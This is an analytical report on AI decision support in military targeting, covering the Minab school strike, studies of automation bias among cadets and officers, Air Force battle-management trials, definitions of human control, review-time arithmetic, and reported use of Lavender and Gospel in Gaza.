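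According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target. This may mean little more than that the site was in the database. Software that picks targets from a list of military sites will propose whatever is on the list, and even a simple program from the 1990s would have done the same. The word "recommended" may have caused the harm if officers took it to mean that the site had been checked.

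David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision. That is probably right, but it does not show how much the software influenced the decision.

Claude's role is also unclear. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas Defense One reported that it recommended none directly. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive said in an interview that he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets.

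AI may have mattered most by making more strikes possible. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Without Maven, they might have hit fewer and left a low-priority building until somebody had checked it. But they might have struck it anyway, since they had its coordinates and planners can prepare an attack on a fixed building long in advance.

### What each check would have caught

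One way to test the competing accounts is to ask what a working check at each step would have revealed. The answers below are inferences from the reported facts.

| Check | What it would probably have revealed |
|---|---|
| Passing the 2019 note to the target database | The school itself, almost seven years early, if someone then corrected the entry |
| A fresh look at the imagery in each review | The separate entrance and the playground, if the reviewer asked what the building was now for |
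| An age limit on entries | That the information was old, though not that the building was a school |
| A test of the coordinates | Nothing, since they matched the building on the list |
| A search of public sources | The school's website and other online activity |
| Target vetting | The school, if the vetters used recent pictures |
| A review by civilian-protection staff | The school, if they had time to examine the site |
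| An AI check limited to the target database | At most the age of the entry, or a contradiction within it |
| An AI check with recent imagery and public sources as well | Quite possibly the school |

The last two rows are relevant to Semafor's claim that AI would have avoided the error. An AI system given only the official entry would be as misinformed as the officer reading it. To do better, it would need the analyst's note, recent pictures or access to the web, and somebody would have to ask it the right question. A vision model built to detect trucks and missile launchers would not flag hopscotch squares. Semafor may well be right about what AI could do, but that does not justify how the military used it.

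The table supports the view that the error began with people and records, because the entry was wrong before anyone opened Maven. Several ordinary checks could have exposed it. The table also gives some support to the claim of overreliance, because an officer who believes that software has already checked for stale data has less reason to ask for vetting.

The age limit reportedly produced a warning, but officers were able to proceed regardless. NATO's measure of timeliness could not prevent that on its own either. On the facts now known, a hard block on old entries would have saved the school, but it would also have delayed strikes on many genuine military targets in the opening hours of a war. Commanders would have pressed for an override, and hurried staff might have renewed the dates without checking the sites. Requiring a named officer to give a reason for each override would at least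 leave a record of who accepted the risk.

Civilian-protection staff are supposed to check who might be inside a target, which the target database does not show. Before the war, the Pentagon had dismantled most of these units on Hegseth's orders. According to Bloomberg's figures, as summarised by Erfan, their staff fell by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people across the department, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. None of them reviewed the Minab site. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that Wes Bryant, a former adviser to the Pentagon's centre for civilian protection, said nobody had gone back to verify what was on the ground.

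A rough calculation shows how the cut at Central Command may have affected the checking of targets. If checking one target for signs of civilian use takes half an hour, checking a thousand takes 500 hours. Ten people could do that in a little over a working week, but one person would need twelve and a half weeks. The old team could have covered a list drawn up well in advance, though perhaps not one that was still growing just before the war began. The team might still have missed the school, but one official had almost no chance of getting through the list.

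### What has changed since

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a Bloomberg report of September 2026. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Staff now use more public information about civilian activity and follow stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

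These changes address the right problem, but they also suggest that Maven did not do this job before, or did it badly. No published test shows how well the new functions work. A good test would run the software on the Minab file as it stood on 27 February and on hundreds of other sites whose real use is known, then count the schools it misses and the military sites it wrongly flags. Too many false alarms would leave officers with more warnings than they have time to follow up, as happened in February.

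The accounts describe fewer changes to staff and databases, and none describes the Pentagon rebuilding its civilian-protection teams. In April, the Pentagon revised an unpublished targeting document, seen by Bloomberg, which calls for everyone involved to share standardised intelligence and not rely on local databases. MARS, which is supposed to help with this, is still unfinished.

Maven still cannot correct the official database by itself, and for good reason, since software that rewrites intelligence records could spread its own mistakes. But if Maven flags a building as a school and nobody copies the finding into the official record, the warning will remain in a separate system, like the analyst's 2019 note, and anyone who consults the database directly will still see the building listed as a naval base.

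## When do military users trust AI advice too much or too little?

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Anyone at US Central Command who assumed that the record on the Minab site was sound because Maven gave no warning about it made this kind of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice from the machine. Experiments deal mostly with errors of commission, which are easier to stage.

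Excessive trust is hard to measure from acceptance rates alone. A user who accepts 95 of a machine's 100 recommendations trusts it too much if 80 are right, but too little if 99 are. Even if 80 are right and the user accepts exactly 80, that is weak evidence of good judgement, because a careless user could accept some of the wrong recommendations and reject some of the right ones.

### Two kinds of shootdown

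During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in separate accidents, killing three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) traces the accidents partly to a mistake by the software that tracked aircraft and was supposed to tell friends from enemies. Human and technical failures allowed the mistake to go uncorrected. The units' established practice was also to default to the automated settings.

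Military users can also trust a system's advice too little. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output in favour of their own wrong judgement.

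Both cases involve more than individual psychology. A Patriot crew that leaves the system on automatic because its unit always does is following its organisation's level of trust. The sailors on the Vincennes may have misread or overlooked what the system showed them without holding any view about its reliability. Still, the two cases show why simple advice is risky. Telling crews to be more sceptical of machines might have saved the aircraft over Iraq, but it could only have made things worse on the Vincennes.

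### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn and her colleagues surveyed 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to find out whether future officers follow wrong AI advice more often than other people do. Each cadet judged whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. The cadets did five untimed practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds with seven or ten seconds for each. In the five harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden.

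The cadet gave an answer, received advice from a supposed team member, and could then keep the answer or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right or wrong. In about one round in nine, they gave no advice.

The comparison group was 702 civilians from an earlier survey in nine countries, all 25 or younger with some university education. The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide.

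| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| The same error, in wrong-advice trials only, adjusted for background | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting the AI's correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The two pairs of error rates describe nearly the same result. The lower rates are errors as a share of all trials, including those in which the AI was right and this mistake was impossible. The higher rates come from a statistical model of 870 trials with wrong advice, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. On either measure, the cadets made the mistake less than half as often.

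Skill may explain part of the gap. The civilians got 52 per cent right in the practice rounds, and chance alone would give 50 per cent with two possible answers, so many were close to guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a machine said to have passed extensive tests, even if the advice turns out to be wrong. The cadets had better reason to trust their own judgement. The gap remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a coarse measure of skill.

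### What the aversion figures count

In the last row of the table, both cadets and civilians appear to have rejected correct AI advice more than four times in ten. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people were much more prone to algorithm aversion than to automation bias, but the trial counts suggest a more mundane explanation for the high rejection rates.

Four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice. With 236 cadets and five easier rounds each, one would expect

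236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524

easier rounds with AI advice, and for the 702 civilians about 1,560. The reported totals, 516 and 1,592, are close to that. But the advice was right or wrong at random, so it should have contradicted a person's first answer only about half the time, however good the person was. If the researchers had counted only disagreements, there would have been about 262 trials for the cadets. They seem to have counted every easier round with AI advice, including those in which the AI and the cadet already agreed.

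This matters because the researchers defined following advice as switching to it. A cadet who correctly called a plane hostile, received the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as rejecting correct advice. Someone who identified every aircraft correctly would never switch, and would score as averse in every round where the AI was right, about 50 per cent of the total. Scores of 44 and 45 per cent are not far below that, so they are very weak evidence of distrust.

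A rough reconstruction for the cadets gives a different picture. It assumes that the AI was right in half of the 516 trials and that the cadets' first answers were as accurate as in practice. In the 258 trials with correct advice, they would have started out wrong about 59 times. Since 229 of these trials ended without a switch, the advice changed their minds 29 times, or about half the times they needed it. In the 258 trials with wrong advice, they would have started out right about 199 times, and the advice misled them in 20 of these, or 10 per cent.

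On these assumptions, the cadets were about five times as likely to follow the AI when it was right as when it was wrong. Even if their accuracy fell to 70 per cent under time pressure, the ratio would stay above three. They still refused good advice about 30 times and accepted bad advice 20 times, so they may have been somewhat averse to the AI's advice, but the gap is far smaller than 229 against 20. The same calculation is too unreliable for the civilians, because their practice scores were so close to chance. A count limited to disagreements would settle the question, and the researchers presumably have the data. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

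### Trust in a label

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when their adviser had supposedly been tested extensively, and in 4.6 per cent when it was supposedly still in testing. They changed them about as often when the adviser was a machine (6.5 per cent) as when it was a person (6.1 per cent). Neither factor affected how often the young civilians changed their answers. The direction of these results is more reliable than the exact rates, because the overall switching rate in the paper's tables is about twice the rate in its text.

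Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of calibrated trust, and the behaviour was sensible given what the cadets knew. But the cadets had adjusted their trust to an on-screen label that had no connection with the quality of the advice, which was right or wrong by chance. If a supplier or testing office makes such a label too favourable, it will mislead the very officers who respond best to evidence.

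The researchers suggest that West Point's teaching on AI and military decisions helps explain the cadets' results, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI and were warier of it. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, by 6.9 percentage points, while more civilians agreed than disagreed, by 26.6 points. Yet in the statistical model, neither knowledge of AI nor attitudes to it predicted who would follow wrong advice. West Point also selects its students, and the cadets expect to use such systems in combat, so they may have taken the task more seriously.

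There are other reasons to be cautious about these results. The civilians answered in 2022, three years before the cadets and mostly before ChatGPT was released. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and those who did earned a small course credit. No participant was tired, frightened or responsible for a death. The test also did not measure errors of omission, which may have mattered more at Minab.

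Two features of the study's design probably made automation bias less likely than it would be in military use. Participants gave an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a targeting officer using Maven may see the machine's recommendation first. The error rates also come only from rounds in which participants could check the answer themselves. An officer looking at a six-year-old database entry for a building hundreds of kilometres away is in a situation more like the harder rounds, where participants could not see the decisive feature.

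### A little knowledge

The civilians came from the study by Horowitz and Kahn, who gave the same aircraft test to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. They theorized that people who know a little about AI would rely on it most because they would be overconfident, while people who know nothing about it would be wary and people who know a lot would understand its limits.

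The results roughly fit that curve. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, rose to 25 per cent as background increased, and then fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. The peak was near the average level of background, so the people most likely to switch were fairly ordinary members of the public who had heard about AI and used some of it.

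The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks. It shows how often people changed their answers after any AI advice, good or bad, and switching from a wrong answer to a right one is good use of the AI. The expert end of the curve also rests on few people, since only 25 of about 9,000 respondents answered both of the survey's knowledge questions fully correctly. The study also compares people who already differed in what they knew, rather than following the same people through a course.

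Even so, the curve suggests a possible risk for armed forces that plan to give everyone a short introduction to AI, because a morning's training might move a wary beginner up to the peak. Nobody has tested this on soldiers. A course that let people watch the system fail would probably work better than one that only showed them how to use it.

Confidence in one's own ability also mattered. Participants who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores. This is mostly reasonable, since weaker performers have more to gain from help. Describing the adviser as well tested had less effect on people who generally distrusted AI, so test results may do little to persuade committed sceptics.

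### What soldiers do when the question is a strike

Identifying a plane from its wing tips is a perceptual task in which a wrong answer has no lethal consequences. Experiments about lethal force have found people more reluctant to rely on machines.

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting. They tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI. The difference was largest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more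 detailed information. The team found no evidence of automation bias.

This study is the best evidence so far against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes. However, it compares trust in an AI with trust in an analyst, and people can trust both too much. A lower approval rate for the AI is also a mistake only if its information was at least as good as the analyst's. Commanders may want soldiers to hesitate before a strike that would kill many civilians, whatever the source of the information. Shereshevsky calls it a single study with clear limitations.

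This also seems inconsistent with reports from Gaza that Israeli operators approved suggestions from an AI system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Soldiers may be more careful when they know that researchers are watching. But Kahn and colleagues think that the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, whoever set that level made the important decision about trust, much as the Patriot units' habits shaped what their crews did.

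Senior American officers also say that their trust in AI is conditional. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read several short descriptions of an AI-enabled technology in a large war and rated their trust in it. The descriptions randomly varied nine features, such as precision, human oversight and civilian deaths, so Lushenko could estimate each one's effect separately.

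Civilian deaths affected trust most. On a scale from 0 to 1, the highest level of deaths lowered trust by 0.31 compared with zero to two deaths. Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. Whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no clear difference. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI, "no matter how good it is."

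The officers gave opinions about imaginary systems and never had to accept or reject a recommendation. An officer who sincerely insists on human oversight may still click "accept" late in a long shift. The officers also knew each system's results when they judged it. Almost anyone would lose trust in a tool after learning that it had killed many civilians, and without matching descriptions of human-run operations, it is hard to say how much of the effect is specific to AI.

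Australian researchers observed the choices people made in realistic simulations that required decisions about lethal force. They report in *Do AI-enabled decision support systems improve ethical choices on the battlefield?* that participants may not take an AI tool's output into account at all. This is different from bias toward AI advice or aversion to it, and perhaps common, because a busy person can ignore a tool without having any opinion of it.

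### When the machine is usually right

Overreliance grows as systems improve. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This happens because checking an accurate system rarely turns up an error. If a system is wrong once in a hundred recommendations and each check takes two minutes, a user spends more than three hours checking for every error found, and most people stop well before that.

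Whether users are wrong to stop checking AI advice depends on the stakes and on how accurate they would be without it. Suppose an analyst working alone is right 85 per cent of the time and the software 99 per cent. Accepting all of the software's advice would cut errors from fifteen in a hundred to one. But American forces struck about 340 targets a day in Iran, and at that pace one error in a hundred would mean three or four wrong targets a day, all approved by people who had learned that the system was reliable.

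The best official evidence that machines can outperform military staff comes from the US Air Force's DASH experiments, short trials in which companies' AI tools and military operators work on the same battle-management problems. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed, accuracy* reports that in the second trial, in 2025, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems within an hour, with accuracy on par with people's. One algorithm gave valid recommendations only 70 per cent of the time, though a single adjustment would have raised that above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, a batch of 6,000 would contain 1,800 invalid recommendations that people would have to find. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts the enthusiastic press release with more measured remarks at a conference a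 few days later.

In the third trial, held in Las Vegas in September 2025, American, Canadian and British operators took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48 per cent of which were viable and tactically valid. AI tools took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97 per cent (Henley, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*).

The headline figure compares the best machine with typical people. Six companies and one Air Force team brought tools, and the figure would be the same if all but the best tool had done badly. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, listed further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems under stress. Most participants knew air operations but also had to deal with space, cyber and naval matters,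 and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Participants had about 20 pages of background to absorb, and many forgot or misremembered it.

The company behind the winning tool had carefully prepared the same material for its software, reformatting the spreadsheets and translating the narrative passages. In a real headquarters, somebody would have to do that work too, probably in a hurry and with worse data. Producing courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's planning model, and Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

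The result still has some value. People in war do face unfamiliar problems while tired and inexperienced, and software that retains all 20 pages has a real advantage. For this sort of planning, rejecting good advice could easily do more harm than accepting bad advice.

Operators' trust grew during the trial. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who was sceptical at first, told Henley that some of the AI's plans were "about 80% solutions" and that this had increased her trust. This attitude treats the output as a draft, which works if the user can tell which fifth of the plan is wrong. The official account gives no figures on how often operators caught the flawed plans. Until the Air Force publishes some, the growth in trust shows that people liked the tools, but not whether their trust matched the tools' reliability.

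### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Training is the most popular remedy for too much or too little trust, and governments have already included it in international declarations on military AI. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026), a study carried out with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, describes the human as the most vulnerable element of military AI and recommends standards for continuous training of commanders, operators and policymakers. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the US Air Force will need new doctrine, training and permissions to make its people comfortable with AI agents. Comfort is a risky aim, because a course can make people more comfortable with a system without making them better at spotting its errors.

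The evidence that training helps is suggestive at best. The West Point cadets did well, but they were not randomly assigned to their education, and the nine-country study suggests that a little knowledge can increase reliance on AI. A convincing trial would randomly assign half of a group of officers to a course, then test the whole group some weeks later with AI advice of known reliability.

Telling users how well tested a system is changes what they do, at least among the cadets. It takes little effort and can help users calibrate their trust if the statement is true for the task at hand. A tool that passed its tests on desert imagery needs a different statement when it is used over a forest or a city. The statement should also include what the tests covered.

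Independent checking has the strongest support. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, who found that the most effective designs prompt users to think critically about a machine's output and verify it themselves. One inexpensive version would be to have analysts record their own judgement before the software shows its recommendation, as the aircraft test did. The check must also draw on information from outside the record the machine used.

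Checking targets takes time, which these systems are meant to save. At two minutes each, checking 340 targets a day would take more than 11 hours. A large staff could manage that, but one planner could not do it alongside the planning.

Explanations of AI advice have mixed effects. In the Israeli experiments, more detail about the basis of a recommendation removed the preference for human analysts and, according to the abstract, led to more thoughtful evaluation. Romeo and Conti warn that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can encourage misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation can also be accurate when the data behind the recommendation is wrong. For example, software could have correctly reported that it proposed the Minab site because the official database listed it as military.

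## What does human control mean when AI prepares the decision?

An analyst who rightly doubts an AI recommendation can do little without time to check it and authority to stop the strike. CNN reported that Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI "is not making lethal decisions". According to CNN, the law holds commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions and their consequences, but otherwise sets no explicit limits on where AI may help. The dispute is over how much a person must do to count as making the decision.

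### Five formulas

Governments, soldiers and campaigners use five main phrases to describe human control, and no treaty defines them. The table shows the minimum that each phrase, read in its ordinary sense, requires of someone who supervises an AI system or approves a strike it proposes.

| Formula | What the person must know | What the person must have time for | What the person must be able to change |
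|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | That the system is waiting for an answer | Pressing a button | Whether this action goes ahead |
| Human on the loop | What the system is doing, and when it is going wrong | Noticing a problem and stepping in before it is too late | An action already under way |
| Meaningful human control | What the target is, how good the evidence is, who might be harmed and how the system tends to fail | Checking anything doubtful | The outcome, by refusing, delaying or asking for other options |
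| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Whatever the armed force considers appropriate | The same | The same, and perhaps only the general rules for using the system |
| Context-appropriate human involvement | More for bombing a city block than for routing fuel | More when the stakes are high and the target will not move | Possibly nothing, since a person can be involved without having a veto |

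A human "in the loop" must approve a strike before it goes ahead, whereas a human "on the loop" can only stop a strike that will otherwise proceed. An operator on the loop who looks away for a minute may therefore miss the only chance to object. Writers don't always distinguish the two. Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* says commanders should remain "the final arbiters of lethal force" and calls this human-on-the-loop decision-making, but a commander who must approve each strike is in the loop.

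Decision support can also end up under on-the-loop control without anyone choosing it. A commander may have to approve each strike on a target list, but if the list carries over from one day to the next, every entry stays on it until somebody steps in to remove it. The school in Minab stayed in the target database as part of a naval base because nobody corrected the entry for years.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that on-the-loop oversight breaks down in realistic conditions, partly because of automation bias and short decision windows. This is too sweeping as a general claim, since someone supervising the route of a supply convoy may have hours to object. It is much more plausible for a targeting cell in the first days of a war.

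The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" comes from the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. A House committee wants to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. In a letter to Congress, ARI (2026) objects that the phrase is undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time. At talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in March 2026, American diplomats declined to accept fixed thresholds that could constrain operations, while several other states wanted binding language on "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports.

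The case for flexibility is reasonable, because a rule requiring ten minutes of review would allow far too long for an incoming missile and far too short a time for a bomb on an apartment block. But if a standard contains no numbers or tests, an officer who thinks 90 seconds was too short can't show that the standard was broken. "Context-appropriate" has the same weakness unless someone writes down what each context requires. The noun that follows it also matters, because "control" implies that a person can change the result, whereas someone who only receives a copy of the target list is arguably "involved".

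Meaningful human control is the most demanding of the five. It began as a response to the fear that autonomous weapons would roam a battlefield unsupervised for long periods. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how soldiers work with robots, defines it broadly as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system's actions and can intervene. This definition suits a robot better than a decision support system. An officer may be able to reject any of Maven's proposals, or switch it off, and still know nothing about the building on the screen. When software gives advice, people need to control the decision, and controlling the software is only part of that.

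The paper proposes replacing "control" with "command", because a chain of people makes decisions before anyone deploys a system. In targeting, too, a commander who lets software propose any site above 70 per cent confidence decides more than the officer who later approves the sites one by one. But "command" could be used to excuse a poor final check. That check matters because a commander who sets a sensible rule in January can't know who will have moved into a building by June.

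In their letter, ARI and two other signatories describe the minimum more concretely, saying that an operator must approve each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". That information has to include how the software fails, such as how often it mistakes schools for barracks, and it may not exist because nobody has measured it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they test it, so they end up testing it on the battlefield.

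Some of the information must also come from outside the system. A bill before Congress would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for five years, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The idea is sound, but the wording may not achieve its purpose. Staff enter much of America's official target database by hand, so an officer could have met the requirement by checking the Minab site against it and would still have confirmed the mistake.

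### How approval becomes a formality

A person who approves every strike can still have very little influence over which buildings get hit, partly because software has already chosen what that person sees. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* describes a fictional army whose algorithms scan satellite pictures for unusual activity and flag twelve sites in a month. One is a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go.

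Suppose the algorithms monitor 1,000 buildings, two of which hide weapons. They flag both, but also wrongly flag 1 per cent of the other 998, or about ten, which makes twelve in total. The software is right about 99 per cent of the buildings, yet only one in six flagged buildings hides weapons. The reviewer sees only the twelve flagged buildings. Some of the other 988 may also have trucks outside, and without seeing them it is hard to judge how suspicious a truck is.

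The menu of responses can narrow the choice further. If the screen lists three ways to strike the community centre, ranked by speed and fuel, an officer may spend the available minutes comparing them. The menu could also include "Wait two days and look again", but only if a designer adds it.

Refusing also tends to take more work than agreeing. A reviewer might have 100 targets to check in a 12-hour shift, or 7.2 minutes for each. Approving a target takes one click, but refusing one could take 20 minutes, because the reviewer has to write down the reason, call the analyst and explain the gap to a commander who wanted a full list. If 30 of the targets are bad, refusing them all would take ten hours and leave two hours for the other 70, or less than two minutes each. The more bad targets there are on the list, the less time the reviewer has to check the others. Most people in that position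 would start approving doubtful targets, even if they didn't trust the machine.

Designers could ask for a short reason for approvals as well as rejections, although busy users would soon paste in the same sentence each time. Adding staff when the workload is high would help more.

Engineers have also proposed software that selects which stages of targeting need a human check, based on the algorithm's confidence and the commander's tolerance for risk. People would always authorise the final fire mission. This would save attention for difficult cases, provided the confidence score measures the right thing. In the invented warehouse case, the 94 per cent score was about the trucks, not about who worked inside.

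Outside observers cannot easily tell whether approval has become a formality. A 98 per cent approval rate may mean that the target list is excellent or that the reviewers are not reading it. Airport security services test for a similar problem by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray feed and counting how many the screeners notice. Armed forces could do the same in exercises. If they planted 50 mislabelled schools among the proposed targets and the reviewers stopped ten, the review would have caught a fifth of the planted errors.

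### The arithmetic of review time

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. A day has 86,400 seconds, so that is one target about every 86 seconds. This figure is easy to misread, because 86 seconds is the average gap between strikes, and many people can review targets at once. The number of reviewers needed is

targets × minutes per target / (60 × hours per shift).

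For 1,000 targets and 12-hour shifts, it comes to:

| Time spent on each target | Total work | Reviewers, each working one shift |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1, for about half a shift |
| 2 minutes | 33 hours | 3 |
| 10 minutes | 167 hours | 14 |
| 30 minutes | 500 hours | 42 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 hours | 167 |

Forty-two people is a small number for a superpower at war, and Maven already had about 50,000 users. Spending half an hour on each target was therefore feasible in principle, if enough of those users knew how to examine one. That is doubtful, given how far the Pentagon had let targeting decline as a career and how few civilian-protection staff it had left.

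The real requirement would be higher. Nobody examines satellite pictures for 12 hours without a break, and with nine hours of useful work per shift, the headquarters would need 56 people instead of 42. Targets also don't arrive evenly. If half of them came in during the first six hours, the headquarters would need 42 people working at once, instead of the 21 needed if targets arrived evenly over the day.

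Adding reviewers also gives the commander no more time if one person has to approve every target. A commander who works through 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift has 43 seconds for each, however carefully others have prepared the files. The usual solution is to delegate. If reviewers settle the clear cases and refer only the doubtful 5 per cent, the commander has 50 to decide and more than 14 minutes for each. This works only if the reviewers can recognise a doubtful case, and the entry on the Minab school may not have looked like one.

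However, planners had prepared many of the targets before the war. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 were fixed sites that staff had examined months earlier for half an hour each, and only 100 were new. Reviewing the new ones at the same pace would take 50 hours of work and need just over four reviewers. Public accounts don't give the true proportions, but a high strike rate on the opening day is weak evidence that anyone rushed.

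An earlier examination of a site is useful only if the facts have not changed since. Spending two minutes on a recent picture of each of the 900 old sites would add 30 hours, bringing the total to 80 hours, or seven people. Two minutes might be enough to notice a change such as a new playground.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The best-known claims that human approval is a formality are about Israel's war in Gaza. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the Israeli military used there. One, the Gospel, lists buildings and other structures to attack. Another, Lavender, rates people by their suspected links to Palestinian armed groups so that the military can label them as targets. An error by the Gospel selects the wrong building, but one by Lavender can lead to a person being targeted for killing wherever they are.

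The allegations come mostly from articles by the Israeli magazine +972 and The Guardian. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) calls these articles devastating and sets them against the army's account. Fortune (2024) summarises what unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the reporters, but could not verify any of it. According to the officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and at one point as many as 37,000 people were on its list. They said they knew Lavender was only 90 per cent accurate. They spent only seconds on each person, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, because the list was so long and most people on it had so little military importance.

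The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* quotes one source who gave each target "20 seconds" and served as a "rubber stamp". It also cites a Middle East Eye report in which an Israeli intelligence source said that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

If the figures are right, ten per cent of the 37,000 people listed, or 3,700, were listed wrongly, though the army attacked fewer people than were on the list, and "90 per cent accurate" can mean several things. Checking that a target was male would remove the women Lavender had listed by mistake, but not a male relative or neighbour whose phone records resembled a fighter's. The officers were checking for an error that was easy to see but probably not the most common.

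Whether proper review was "not feasible" depends on the pace. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 checks take about 206 hours. At half an hour each, they take 18,500 hours, or 37 days for the 42 reviewers in the example above. An army that wanted every name examined could have done this in a few weeks, or faster with more people, but would have had to hold back in the meantime.

The Israeli army denies the substance of the allegations. It told The Guardian that it directs strikes only at military targets and operatives, and it says that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the legal definitions. The army's account and the officers' account can both be true, because the army is describing what its rules require, while the officers described what they did.

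Some later work, including the West Point study by Kahn and colleagues, disputes the claim itself. The 20 seconds may also have been the last step after others had done more thorough work, which would make them much less alarming. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, shows how uncertain this remains. Its author had first argued that the Gospel played a limited role in targeting, then found that the reports on Lavender challenged many assumptions. The article says that outsiders can't fully judge the claims without access to the systems, but concludes that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

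The combined testimony makes it likely that some officers spent seconds on some targets, but it can't show how common that was or what anyone had checked beforehand. Kahn and colleagues prefer the explanation that commanders chose how much confidence to require. That is hardly more comforting, because if commanders knowingly accepted that one name in ten was wrong, people were in control and chose to tolerate a high rate of error.

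### What witnesses told Congress in September 2026

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to secure control over decisions that AI has helped to prepare. They argued that the more AI does to identify and recommend targets, the less time people have to intervene. Their concern extended beyond weapons that choose their own targets.

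This is informed opinion more than new evidence, and it came from one side of the debate. The notice for the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and an ethics centre at the University of Massachusetts, but nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir. Still, the central claim needs little evidence, because each proposal gets less attention if software multiplies the number of proposals while the number of reviewers stays the same.

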